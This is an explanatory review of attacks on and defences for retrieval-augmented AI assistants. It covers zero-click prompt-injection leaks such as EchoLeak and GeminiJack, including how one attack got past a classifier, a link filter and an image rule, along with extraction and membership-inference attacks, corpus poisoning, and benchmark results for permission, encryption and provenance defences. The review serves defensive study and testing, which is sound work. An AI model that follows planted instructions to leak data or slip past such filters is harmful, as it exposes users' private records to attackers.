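In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email, it followed the instructions, looked up other internal data and put that data into the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically to display the answer, which sent the data out without the employee clicking on anything.

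Copilot had defences at several points along this path. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, describes how the attack got past a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removed links from answers, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. The link filter missed a less common way of writing a link. The browser rule allowed images from a Microsoft service, which fetched the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf.

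Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on an earlier Copilot flaw that also began with an email and ended with inbox data in a web address, but the user had to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

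The GeminiJack flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and Vertex AI Search, its platform for building search tools. Noma Security found it in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The attacker shared a document, calendar invitation or email containing instructions. SecurityWeek reports that nobody had to open it, because an employee's later search on a related topic would retrieve it. The assistant then followed the instructions with that employee's permissions, and the data again left in an image request.

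Noma and Google resolved the issue by November 2025, but SC Media reports that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details of the fix. Noma's demonstration was a proof of concept, so it can't show whether anyone had used the flaw against a real company.

Checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped either attack, because the employee was allowed to read both the planted item and the private documents. A scan for instructions can miss new wording, as Microsoft's did. Blocking every outgoing request would have stopped documents from leaking this way, but a rule that exempted one trusted service did not.

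A browser rule also can't block a request that comes from the provider's own servers. This happened in ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it had access to a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated tests. In laboratory tests by Chang and colleagues, a planted email similarly led to a leaked key, but the setup had no classifier like Microsoft's.

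### Leaks through ordinary answers

An attacker with a normal user account may not need to plant anything. Xu and colleagues describe several methods of membership inference, which tests whether a particular record is among the system's documents. The attacker must already know what the record would contain. The simplest method is to ask the system directly whether a certain text appears in its documents. Others compare the record with the system's answers, or ask questions that the system could answer only if it had the record. Someone who knows a colleague's unusual combination of symptoms could ask a clinic's assistant about it, and a suspiciously specific answer would suggest that the colleague is a patient there. S-RAG, one of the methods in the survey, puts the same technique to legitimate use by letting people check whether a system has taken in their personal data.

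Extraction attacks aim to recover documents the attacker hasn't seen. A system that retrieves five passages per question reveals little at a time, but the attacker can use each answer to choose the next question. *Connect the Dots* (2026) presents a method that links the facts extracted so far in a graph and uses the graph to choose each new question. The method covered up to 84.4% of a corpus within 1,000 questions, and stayed effective when the system reworded the questions before searching. Limiting how much each answer may contain would slow this attack but might not stop it.

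### KE-Bench: extraction stage by stage

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic comparison of extraction attacks in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. Their benchmark, which Xu and colleagues call KE-Bench, runs six attacks against four defences on medical conversations, the Enron emails, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia, with three embedding models and four generators.

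KE-Bench measures retrieval and generation separately before combining them. Its retrieval measure is

retrieval extraction = distinct target passages retrieved / all passages retrieved, counting repeats

A score of 60% means that 60 of every 100 retrieved passages were new to the attacker. It doesn't measure the share of the corpus that the attacker obtained. The next table shows this score averaged over the four datasets. The threshold defence discards any passage that isn't similar enough to the question, even if it ranks in the top k. In the last two columns, the researchers also made the attacker avoid questions that resembled earlier ones.

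| Attack and how it chooses questions | No defence | Threshold | More varied questions, no defence | More varied questions, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% | 12.4% | 7.7% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% | 25.1% | 14.3% |
| Random points in the embedding space | 56.9% | 28.7% | 71.8% | 36.8% |
| DGEA (points far from earlier finds) | 60.9% | 24.0% | 67.2% | 30.4% |
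| CopyBreak (new topics, then text next to earlier finds) | 26.5% | 22.4% | 27.7% | 23.4% |
| IKEA (ordinary-looking questions) | 24.5% | 31.3% | 35.5% | 36.5% |

DGEA is the strongest of the original attacks without a defence, but IKEA is the strongest with the threshold in place. A tester who used only DGEA because it was strongest on the undefended system would conclude that the threshold cuts extraction by more than half. The last two columns show that a fairly simple change improved every attack, so the original scores weren't upper limits.

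IKEA's score unexpectedly rises when the defence is added. One likely reason is that the threshold removes passages from the score's denominator as well as its numerator. The attacker may be retrieving fewer passages overall, with fewer repeats among them, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that more documents leaked.

DGEA worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the retriever, whereas IKEA and CopyBreak worked about as well with a different one. This matters because an outsider often won't know which model a system uses. *LeakDojo* (2026), another study of leakage, assumes the attacker doesn't know the pipeline's structure or settings.

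When told to copy the retrieved text, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repeated more of it than Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B did. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' better instruction-following. The more capable models were not more vulnerable to the IKEA attack, because it never asks for a copy.

The researchers also ran some of the attacks on a Chinese medical dataset. In these tests, the second measure is how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the retrieved text.

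| Defence | DGEA, retrieval | DGEA, wording | IKEA, retrieval | IKEA, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 53.4% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| Threshold | 29.0% | 52.8% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to summarise | 51.8% | 20.8% | 15.3% | 0.0% |

Against DGEA, the threshold reduced retrieval but barely changed copying, while the instruction to summarise reduced copying but barely changed retrieval. The two might therefore work well together, but Qi and colleagues tested defences one at a time and left combinations to future work.

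IKEA's near-zero scores for wording are weak evidence that little private information leaked, because a measure of wording can miss a diagnosis that has been paraphrased. The published formula also lowers IKEA's score. For the other attacks, it adds up one similarity score per passage and divides by the number of passages. For IKEA, it calculates a single score for the whole answer but still divides by the number of passages, so with five passages IKEA can't score above 20%. KE-Bench has a second measure, based on meaning, that can recognise paraphrases.

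A fourth defence in the benchmark uses a language model to block questions that seem intended to extract documents. It stopped most attacks but not IKEA, because IKEA's questions resemble ordinary users' questions.

### Leakage and usefulness

A system that refuses every question leaks nothing, so a leakage score should be reported with a measure of usefulness. In KE-Bench, raising the similarity threshold to 0.5 or above brought retrieval extraction close to zero for nearly all attacks, but the system also failed to find many passages that legitimate users needed.

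SAGE, a defence that Qi and colleagues tested on the two fictional datasets, replaces each document with a rewrite that keeps the meaning but avoids the original wording. It was the best defence at the generation stage and reduced the average similarity in meaning to 53.1%. Similarity in meaning is an awkward measure for this defence, since a rewritten document has to keep much of its meaning to be useful. The researchers estimated that rewriting the Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days.

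Xu and colleagues describe *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) as testing three privacy methods for both how much information still leaks from medical records and how clinically useful the answers remain. Its open-ended questions are realistic for medicine, where an answer may need the patient's age and symptoms but not details that would identify the patient. A count of all repeated text would not distinguish between these two kinds of detail.

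The benchmark draws on a collection of about 167,000 patient summaries from published case reports. Software agents generated the test material and humans checked it. Hospital records are messier, but privacy law makes them hard to share. Another drawback of published reports is that they may be in a language model's training data. If an answer contains a patient's details, the tester has to establish whether they came from the corpus or from the training data.

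*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that few datasets mark which passages are sensitive, which makes it hard to trace a leak from retrieval through context assembly to the answer. It also recommends reporting privacy and usefulness together.

### Permissions have to follow the data

Many companies keep documents with different access rights in one corpus, so the system has to check what each user may read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure protection in RAG, concludes that late checks are much riskier than early ones.

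Suppose an employee asks about staff pay. If the database excludes rows the employee may not read before the search, the retriever never receives the salary file. If the system retrieves the file and removes it afterwards, a mistake in any component that handles it in between could expose it. If the system puts the file in the prompt with an instruction to keep it secret, the employee only needs to write a prompt that gets the model to reveal it.

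The survey reports a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which checks inside the database reduced leakage between tenants (customers who share one system) from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The difference is about two queries, and zero leaks in 1,000 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. A better reason to use such checks is that they exclude forbidden documents by rule, regardless of the query.

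Such a rule depends on correct labels. According to the survey, defences for systems combining ordinary and graph-based retrieval remain vulnerable if someone randomly corrupts 5–10% of the documents' labels. One filter that instead infers confidentiality from the text caught only 74.35% of the relevant cases when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

*Securing the Agent* (2026) tests for leaks with checks on and off, and with the software that coordinates the search running either on the user's side or on the server. Three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) have 100 documents each. For every configuration, the researchers run 300 permitted queries, 300 attempts to get another tenant's documents, and 90 attempts to override the system with instructions. The permitted queries check that the search still works, since a broken search would also produce no leaks.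 The main measure counts an attempt as a leak if it returns at least one forbidden passage, even if the passage never appears in an answer.

Permissions are harder to enforce in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things such as people, companies and documents. An engineer searching for a supplier might find a technical report they are allowed to read. The graph links the supplier to a contract, and the contract to a confidential legal dispute. If the system checked permissions only on the first document, it could follow these links into the legal department's files. Xu and colleagues describe a defence, *Retrieval Pivot*, that checks the user's permissions at each step through the graph and includes an audit of how much leaks.

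A permission check at each step should also cover documents that the system only passes through. If the route from a supplier to a permitted press release goes through a confidential file about a legal dispute, the answer might reveal that the two are connected, even if it doesn't quote the file.

Qi and colleagues found that attackers got more private information per token from a graph than from ordinary passages, because a graph stores the facts without the surrounding prose. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that attackers extracted a larger share of the graph's entities and relationships as they asked more questions.

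### What encryption protects

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) presents SAG, which encrypts each user's passages and embeddings before storing them. Encrypting the passages alone would not be enough. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, identifies embeddings as a source of leaks, despite a common belief that they hide the original text.

When a user logs in and asks a question, SAG decrypts all of that user's passages, combines them with public documents, and then retrieves and answers as usual.

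The security proof covers an attacker who can read the stored data but can't see the keys or anything the system computes while it runs. Zhou and colleagues assume that special hardware protects the keys and computations. This attacker can't tell which of two texts an encrypted passage contains without breaking AES, a standard encryption method.

In one of SAG's two versions, each passage has its own key, and the system calculates each key from the one before:

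keyᵢ₊₁ = HKDF(keyᵢ, user ID)

HKDF is a one-way function, so an attacker who steals one key can't work out the earlier ones. They can work out all the later ones, though, so the first key unlocks everything.

SAG's integrity proof shows that the key to a private passage is correct, but not that the encrypted passage is unchanged. SAG stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each key and checks it before decrypting. Someone with access to the storage could therefore alter part of a private passage without failing this check. Public documents have a stronger safeguard, a keyed checksum of the text and embedding.

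SAG had 0% leakage in experiments with ten attacks on four datasets. Each dataset contributed 100 samples, 90 public and ten private. The attackers had no valid login, so the eight attacks that relied on questions could search only the public documents. Their 0% results show that the separation of public and private documents worked, and would presumably have been the same if the private passages had been stored unencrypted behind the same login check. Only the two attacks that tried to reconstruct text from stored embeddings tested the encryption.

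DGEA's results show how much the attacker's access matters. DGEA was one of the attacks that extracted nothing from SAG, but it had the highest retrieval score of the original attacks in KE-Bench, where the attacker can query the corpus that holds the target documents.

Encryption doesn't determine how much an authorised answer should reveal. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a patient called Mr Brown logs in, asks for his information and gets a description of his symptoms and the doctor's recommendations. That is the intended result for a patient. If a hospital receptionist with permission to look up his appointments got the same answer, it would be a leak, even though SAG had decrypted everything correctly.

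An attack like EchoLeak would also start after decryption. If Mr Brown's private documents included a hostile email, SAG would encrypt it, store it safely, and decrypt it with the rest when he logged in. In the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, so the decrypted passages also had to leave the storage that the proof covers.

SAG's speed on large collections is uncertain because the timing tests covered at most ten passages of 512 characters. The system has to decrypt a user's whole collection before it can search. Decrypting ten passages took less than 0.006 seconds. If the time grows in proportion, the chained version would need close to a minute for 100,000 passages.

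*PRAG* (2026) instead searches an encrypted index. The text stays hidden, but an observer can see which parts of the index each search visits. In a simulated attack, this information revealed 34.7% of the connections in the index. Adding decoy steps and regularly re-encrypting the index reduced the figure to 1.1%. The decoys made searches take 1.28 times as long and slightly reduced their accuracy. SAG's proof covers only data at rest, so it doesn't address this kind of observation.

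### Leakage in different units

These studies all report leakage as a percentage, but the percentages measure different things.

| Study | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, retrieval measure | Distinct target passages retrieved | All passages retrieved, with repeats |
| *Connect the Dots* | Parts of the corpus covered | The whole corpus |
| *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Distinct entities or relationships revealed | All those in the graph |
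| *Securing the Agent* | Attempts that return a forbidden passage | All attempts on another tenant's documents |
| Zhou and colleagues, one of three measures | Private tokens revealed | All private tokens |

Suppose an attacker asks 200 questions of a corpus with 10,000 patient records, and each question retrieves five records. The model refuses 50 of the questions. It answers the other 150 by repeating the retrieved records, 300 of which are distinct. The attack succeeded on 75% of questions and recovered 3% of the corpus. It obtained 30 distinct records for every 100 retrieved, so KE-Bench's combined measure would be 30%.

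All three figures describe the same attack, and an operator who saw only one of them could badly misjudge it. Researchers often score membership inference on another scale, AUROC, which involves no recovered text. Xu and colleagues conclude that severity can't be compared across studies, and recommend reporting the share of the corpus recovered and the number of questions it took. This would make extraction attacks easier to compare, but it wouldn't account for how sensitive the recovered text is, so 300 appointment times would count the same as 300 HIV test results.

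## What would an end-to-end security framework need?

A security framework can be an architecture, meaning a set of controls built into the system, or a method for testing whether those controls work. An operator needs both. Researchers have proposed several architectures for the whole RAG pipeline, but the most complete testing method has been described but not implemented.

### A control for every attack surface

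Xu and colleagues propose a "surface-complete stack" with at least one control for each of their four attack surfaces: the corpus, retrieval, the assembled context and private content. An operator might check documents as they enter the corpus, filter what the retriever returns, have the model read passages separately and enforce each user's permissions. The operator then tests each control against an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its secrets, such as keys.

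An end-to-end framework would need to cover every surface because a control only helps at the stage it protects. An admission check, for example, can't stop a user from extracting documents through ordinary questions. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* finds that researchers usually study privacy techniques in isolation, without examining how they combine across the pipeline.

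Xu and colleagues base the proposal on the gaps in their census and haven't built such a stack, so how large its drawbacks would be is unknown. Small losses from each control could add up. If four controls each independently block 3% of legitimate questions, together they block about 11% (1 − 0.97⁴).

The definition specifies how many controls a system needs but not what information they should use. Four controls that all judge the same retrieved text would satisfy it, even though TriShieldRAG's layers failed together largely because they relied on the same text. The definition also requires a separate test of each control but no test of all the controls together. EchoLeak showed that a system that can send emails or load images needs limits on those actions, but the four surfaces don't list them separately.

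### Keeping raw text away from the answering model

*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that forbids the model writing the answer from reading retrieved text. The design divides the work among four components, all run by language models in the main tests.

Only the Extractor reads the documents. It turns each statement into a "claim card" with fields for the entity, the relation, the object and the source. For example, "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes a card with the entity "Coltsfoot", the relation "supports" and the object "sleep". The Auditor compares the cards and rejects risky claims. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and the Synthesizer writes the answer from those claims alone.

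The Auditor gives each claim the risk score

R = I × (1 − S)

where I is the claim's influence, measured by how much the answer changes without it, and S is the share of claims about the same entity in other documents that agree with it. The Auditor rejects claims with R above 0.65. The following invented example has five documents, each with one claim about who runs OpenAI, and assumes an influence of 0.8 throughout.

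| Claim | Other documents that agree | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, planted in one document | 0 of 4 | 0.8 | Rejected |
| True, in the other four | 3 of 4 | 0.2 | Accepted |
| False, planted in four documents | 3 of 4 | 0.2 | Accepted |
| True, in the one that remains | 0 of 4 | 0.8 | Rejected |

The score works well against a single false document, but an attacker who supplies most of the documents can make it favor false claims over true ones. A claim with an influence of 0.65 or less also passes even if it has no support.

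Yu and colleagues tested the design on five datasets, including SciFact, a set of scientific claims. They used about 50 questions per dataset and retrieved ten documents per question. The attack was Confundo, which trains a model to write planted text that survives chunking, reranking and rewording. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

| System | ASR, average of five datasets | ASR, SciFact | ASR, Natural Questions |
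|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.5% | 62.0% | 8.2% |
| TrustRAG | 26.0% | 60.0% | 8.2% |
| Several models debating | 16.8% | 38.0% | 6.1% |
| RobustRAG | 14.3% | 44.0% | 2.0% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The average is impressive but unstable. On SciFact, the attack success rate for Cordon-MAS was 2% with one random seed and 26.5% in a larger test with another. The attack was already weak on Natural Questions, so that dataset left little room for improvement.

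When there was no attack, Cordon-MAS refused to answer 40% of questions, but it answered only slightly fewer correctly than the undefended system (about 49% compared with about 53%) and far fewer incorrectly (roughly 11% compared with 47%). It did worst on HotpotQA, answering only 40% of questions, because the Extractor reads documents one at a time and misses facts that depend on two of them. Cordon-MAS took 2.2 times as long as the undefended system and cost 2.8 times as much.

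Yu and colleagues argue that poisoning is a problem of information flow rather than detection. They show that a model told to look for contradictions still endorsed false claims on 24% of questions, down from 34%, even though it had noted the contradictions in its written reasoning.

Their ablation test, which removed one component at a time, suggests the opposite. Without the Auditor, the Synthesizer still saw only claim cards, but the average ASR rose from 6% to 41%. Without the Gate, it rose to 29%. The starting 6% differs from the 2.1% in the main test, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but 41% is no better than having no defence. Most of the protection against false claims therefore seems to come from checking them, which is a form of detection.

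Separation might work better against planted commands, which don't fit naturally into a claim card, but the experiments didn't test any. The cards also contain a short text written by the Extractor, which has read the hostile document. An attacker who gained control of the Extractor could use that text to reach the Synthesizer.

The main weakness, as in the invented example, is planted documents that support each other. With several such documents, 70.3% of the false claims got past the Auditor and 63.3% got through the whole pipeline. An improved Auditor, which also checked whether a claim was plausible given the model's own knowledge, lowered this attack's success rate on SciFact from 46.9% to 26.5%. Yu and colleagues conclude that once an attacker controls enough of a corpus, agreement within it can't show whether a claim is true, and the Auditor needs outside evidence such as provenance.

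### Provenance from document to answer

A provenance system could help here by counting four documents from one account as a single source. It would have to keep the record of each source intact from the original document to the final answer, but existing proposals each cover only part of that path.

*D-RAG*, by Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, focuses on how documents are admitted to the corpus. It divides the corpus into subject communities, such as molecular biology, each with a database and a blockchain, a shared log that no single member can rewrite unnoticed. A member proposes a document together with its sources. The experts in the community vote in secret, and the document enters the database if at least 70% of the members approve. The blockchain stores hashes of the document and its sources, so anyone can later check whether either has changed.

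In a community of 20 experts, an attacker would need 14 votes to get a false document in, but seven members could keep a genuine document out by voting no or not voting. A company that changes 100 documents a day would also need at least 1,400 votes a day.

D-RAG hides the proposer's identity to prevent biased reviews. This makes sense for scientific peer review, but if a document turns out to be hostile, the operator can't look up what else the same person proposed.

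Andersen and colleagues measured how long the protocol takes and how well language models rank documents for six questions about aerodynamics, but their experiments didn't include an attack. The cryptography behind proposals and votes took less than 0.6 seconds. Retrieving, ranking and recording the result for one question took two minutes with 20 participants and five minutes with 100. The participants worked one after another, so a real deployment would be faster, but probably still slow for a chat assistant.

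Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, a talk transcript, describes a method that gives each chunk its own cryptographic key so that an operator can trace an answer back to the passages it came from. The speaker says the method detects only tampering that happens after the system has registered a document, so a document that was false from the start gets a valid record. The speaker hopes to stop 58–60% of attacks and says the rest will need another layer, but describes no experiment behind that estimate.

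A valid record doesn't guarantee that the cited evidence produced the answer either. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that uncited passages can shape an answer even when every document is authentic and every citation genuine. To detect this, a tester has to change or remove passages and see whether the answer changes.

Provenance may be most useful after an attack. *RAGtrap*, by Kapelinski and Kreutz, stores a signed record for every passage at ingestion, indexed by source and by content. Once operators know a source is compromised, they can find and remove everything it supplied without deleting unrelated material, whereas RAGForensics finds only the passages behind one reported answer.

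Other projects try to rate how reliable sources are as well as record where text came from. Another *TrustRAG*, from 2026 and different from the filter discussed earlier, describes a blockchain-based system in which each source has a score that changes with users' feedback. An attacker could presumably build up a good score before planting anything false.

### How the three proposals fit together

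| | Surface-complete stack | Cordon-MAS | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A control at each of four surfaces | The answering model sees only checked claims | Signed or hashed records follow each document |
| Evidence | Gaps in published research | ASR of 2.1% on average, with large variation | Timing tests for D-RAG, an estimate for Proof-Carrying Answers |
| Cost | Unknown | 2.2 times the delay, 40% of questions refused | Expert review and slow retrieval in D-RAG |
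| Main weakness | Controls can fail together | Planted documents that agree with each other | False documents from an approved source |

These proposals are compatible. Xu and colleagues provide a checklist, and within it Cordon-MAS could protect the context while a provenance system could protect the corpus. Neither system protects private content, so a framework that combines them would still need permission checks that follow the data through the pipeline.

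Provenance and separation also offset some of each other's weaknesses. An Auditor given the author of each document can ignore repeated claims from one source, and can catch some false documents from approved sources when independent sources contradict them. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. Mohanty and colleagues note that neither Cordon-MAS nor TriShieldRAG has even been tested against the attacks designed for the other.

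### A harness with six stages

Xu and colleagues propose a harness, a common test setup that accepts any attack and any defence. It exposes the six stages of the pipeline, from sources to response and remediation, so a tester can add an attack or a control at each stage and observe what reaches the next. They have specified the harness but not yet built it.

Each test produces a reporting card. The tester records which surface the attack uses, where the defence acts, which security objective is at stake, and whether the attacker is after fixed questions or a broader effect. The card also has entries for

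- the attacker's knowledge and access
- the attacker's budget, such as the number of planted passages or questions asked
- the system's configuration and the assumptions behind the test
- whether the attacker adapted to the defence
- usefulness, latency and statistical uncertainty.

The tester reports different results for each security objective. For integrity, these are how well the system does its job under attack and how often the attacker succeeds. For availability, they are refusals and the resources used. For confidentiality, they are the share of the protected content recovered and the number of questions needed to recover it.

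This would make many published results easier to compare, but earlier results show that the card also needs matched runs with clean and poisoned retrieval, and false-positive rates at the threshold the operator uses. The tester should also record how far each attack got.

The tester should also switch off each layer in turn, as Yu and colleagues did with the Auditor and the Gate. For a system with n controls, this takes n + 1 configurations, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. But if two filters catch the same passages, switching off only one changes nothing, so both look useless. The tester should therefore also switch off pairs of controls that use similar information.

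Finally, the framework should test attacks adapted to each control and attacks adapted to the whole stack. Separate tests can't show how the complete system performs, but if evaluators test only the complete system, a strong control can hide a weak one until someone changes the strong one.

### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, covers RAG in its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Its entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings recommends access controls on the document store, validation of sources and logs of what the system retrieves. The entry on prompt injection recommends regular penetration tests and simulated attacks.

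NIST, the US standards agency, published a *Generative AI Profile* in 2024 to accompany its general AI risk management framework. The profile suggests red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and a new risk assessment after an organisation adds RAG to a model. The general framework also calls for evaluation under conditions similar to deployment.

Both documents are voluntary, and neither requires testing. Their advice supports testing the complete system, but they don't set out a procedure for following an attack from a source document to the final answer. An operator could follow the OWASP entries by checking each control separately. Both organisations revise their guidance, so newer editions may be available.

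### A reporting card for a help-desk assistant

Suppose a software company has an assistant that answers employees' IT questions from official guides and old support tickets. Customers can submit tickets by email, so an outsider can add text to the corpus. An attacker wants employees who ask about password resets to get a fake support number. The company tests this attack on a copy of the system. The figures in this example are invented.

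| Entry | Help-desk assistant |
|---|---|
| Surface and objective | Corpus, integrity |
| Target | Future questions about password resets, in wording the attacker doesn't know |
| Knowledge and access | Knows how every control works and can submit tickets, but can't log in or see the corpus |
| Budget | Three tickets, prepared on a system the attacker built to resemble the real one |
| Configuration | 40,000 documents, ten passages per question, recorded versions of every model, prompt and threshold |
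| Assumptions | The official guides are genuine and no employee account is compromised |
| Adaptive status | Adapted to the whole stack (separate cards cover each control) |
| Correct answers without an attack | 264 of 300 with the controls off, 252 with them on |
| Typical response time | 2.0 seconds with the controls off, 3.1 with them on |
| Attack success | 96 of 300 with the controls off, 3 of 300 with them on |
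| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the ASR with controls on: 0.2% to 2.9% |

Without the planted tickets, the same 300 questions never produce the fake number, so the attack accounts for all the successes. The next table shows the attack at each of the six stages.

| Stage | Control | Questions on which the attack is still alive | Effect on legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Label on tickets from outside | 300 of 300 | None |
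| Ingestion and indexing | Scan for hidden text and commands, which stops one of the three tickets | 300 of 300 | 1% of genuine tickets wait for review |
| Retrieval and reranking | No more than one outside ticket in the top ten | 120 of 300 | Right guide found for 94% of questions, down from 95% |
| Context assembly | Filter for suspicious passages | 60 of 120 | 4% of harmless passages removed |
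| Generation | Instruction to take contact details only from official guides | 12 of 60 | Nine more questions refused |
| Response | Check of phone numbers against the company directory | 3 of 12 | Two correct answers blocked |

If the company tested only the filter, it would find a miss rate of 50% and might replace it. The complete test gives a better idea of where to spend money. Switching off the directory check raises the number of successful attacks from three to 12, while switching off the filter raises it only to five. The directory check is also the only control that relies on information the attacker can't write.

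With the filter on, the attack succeeds three times whether or not the ingestion scan is running, but with both off it succeeds 24 times. The scan and the filter catch similar text, so the company needs to keep at least one of them.

The card covers only one goal. An attack that planted a false web address would never reach the directory check, so it needs its own card. So does an employee's attempt to get salary files out of the assistant.

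### Is full testing practical?

Testing the help-desk assistant with different controls switched off would take less than a day. It has five controls that can be switched off, not counting the source label. Testing it with all of them on, all of them off, and each one off in turn takes seven configurations. With 300 questions, each run with and without planted tickets, that makes 4,200 answers. At 3.1 seconds each, they take less than four hours even one at a time. All 32 combinations would need 19,200 answers, or about 17 hours.

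So the main expense for a system like this is staff time, because people have to design the adaptive attacks, check a sample of the judged answers and repeat the work for each goal. Computing time would be the main expense for a system that takes minutes per question, as D-RAG did in its tests. A sensible compromise is to run the cheaper stage-level tests after every small change and save the full test for major releases. A system that can send money or expose medical records justifies more testing than one that looks up the canteen menu.

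The objection that results don't carry over from one deployment to another is harder to answer. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the same attack on the same undefended system succeeded on 62% of questions from SciFact and 8% of those from Natural Questions. The poison fraction at which TriShieldRAG's consistency score failed also varied widely between corpora. An operator who assumed that such a published figure applied to their own system could be badly wrong.

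This is a good reason to distrust published rates and the best argument for local testing. Researchers can share the harness, the attacks and what they know about how defences fail, and operators can measure the rates on their own systems. Small organisations may not have the staff to do this, but their suppliers could publish cards for several corpora, which would at least show how widely the results vary.

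Components also change after the test. Employees edit documents every day, and a provider may update a hosted model without much notice. A card is evidence about one configuration on one date, so it has to list the versions. The record of each stage helps limit retesting. If the generator changes, the tester can replay the saved prompts to get a quick first result. A new embedding model changes what the system retrieves, so everything from indexing onwards has to run again.

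A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful over time, because developers gradually adjust the system until it passes. The company needs new adaptive attacks from time to time, and it should expect some attacks to succeed between tests. The last of the six stages includes remediation, so the company should test that too. In the help-desk example, someone would report a fake number, and the testers would measure how long it takes to find every ticket from the same sender, remove them and confirm that the assistant gives the right number again.
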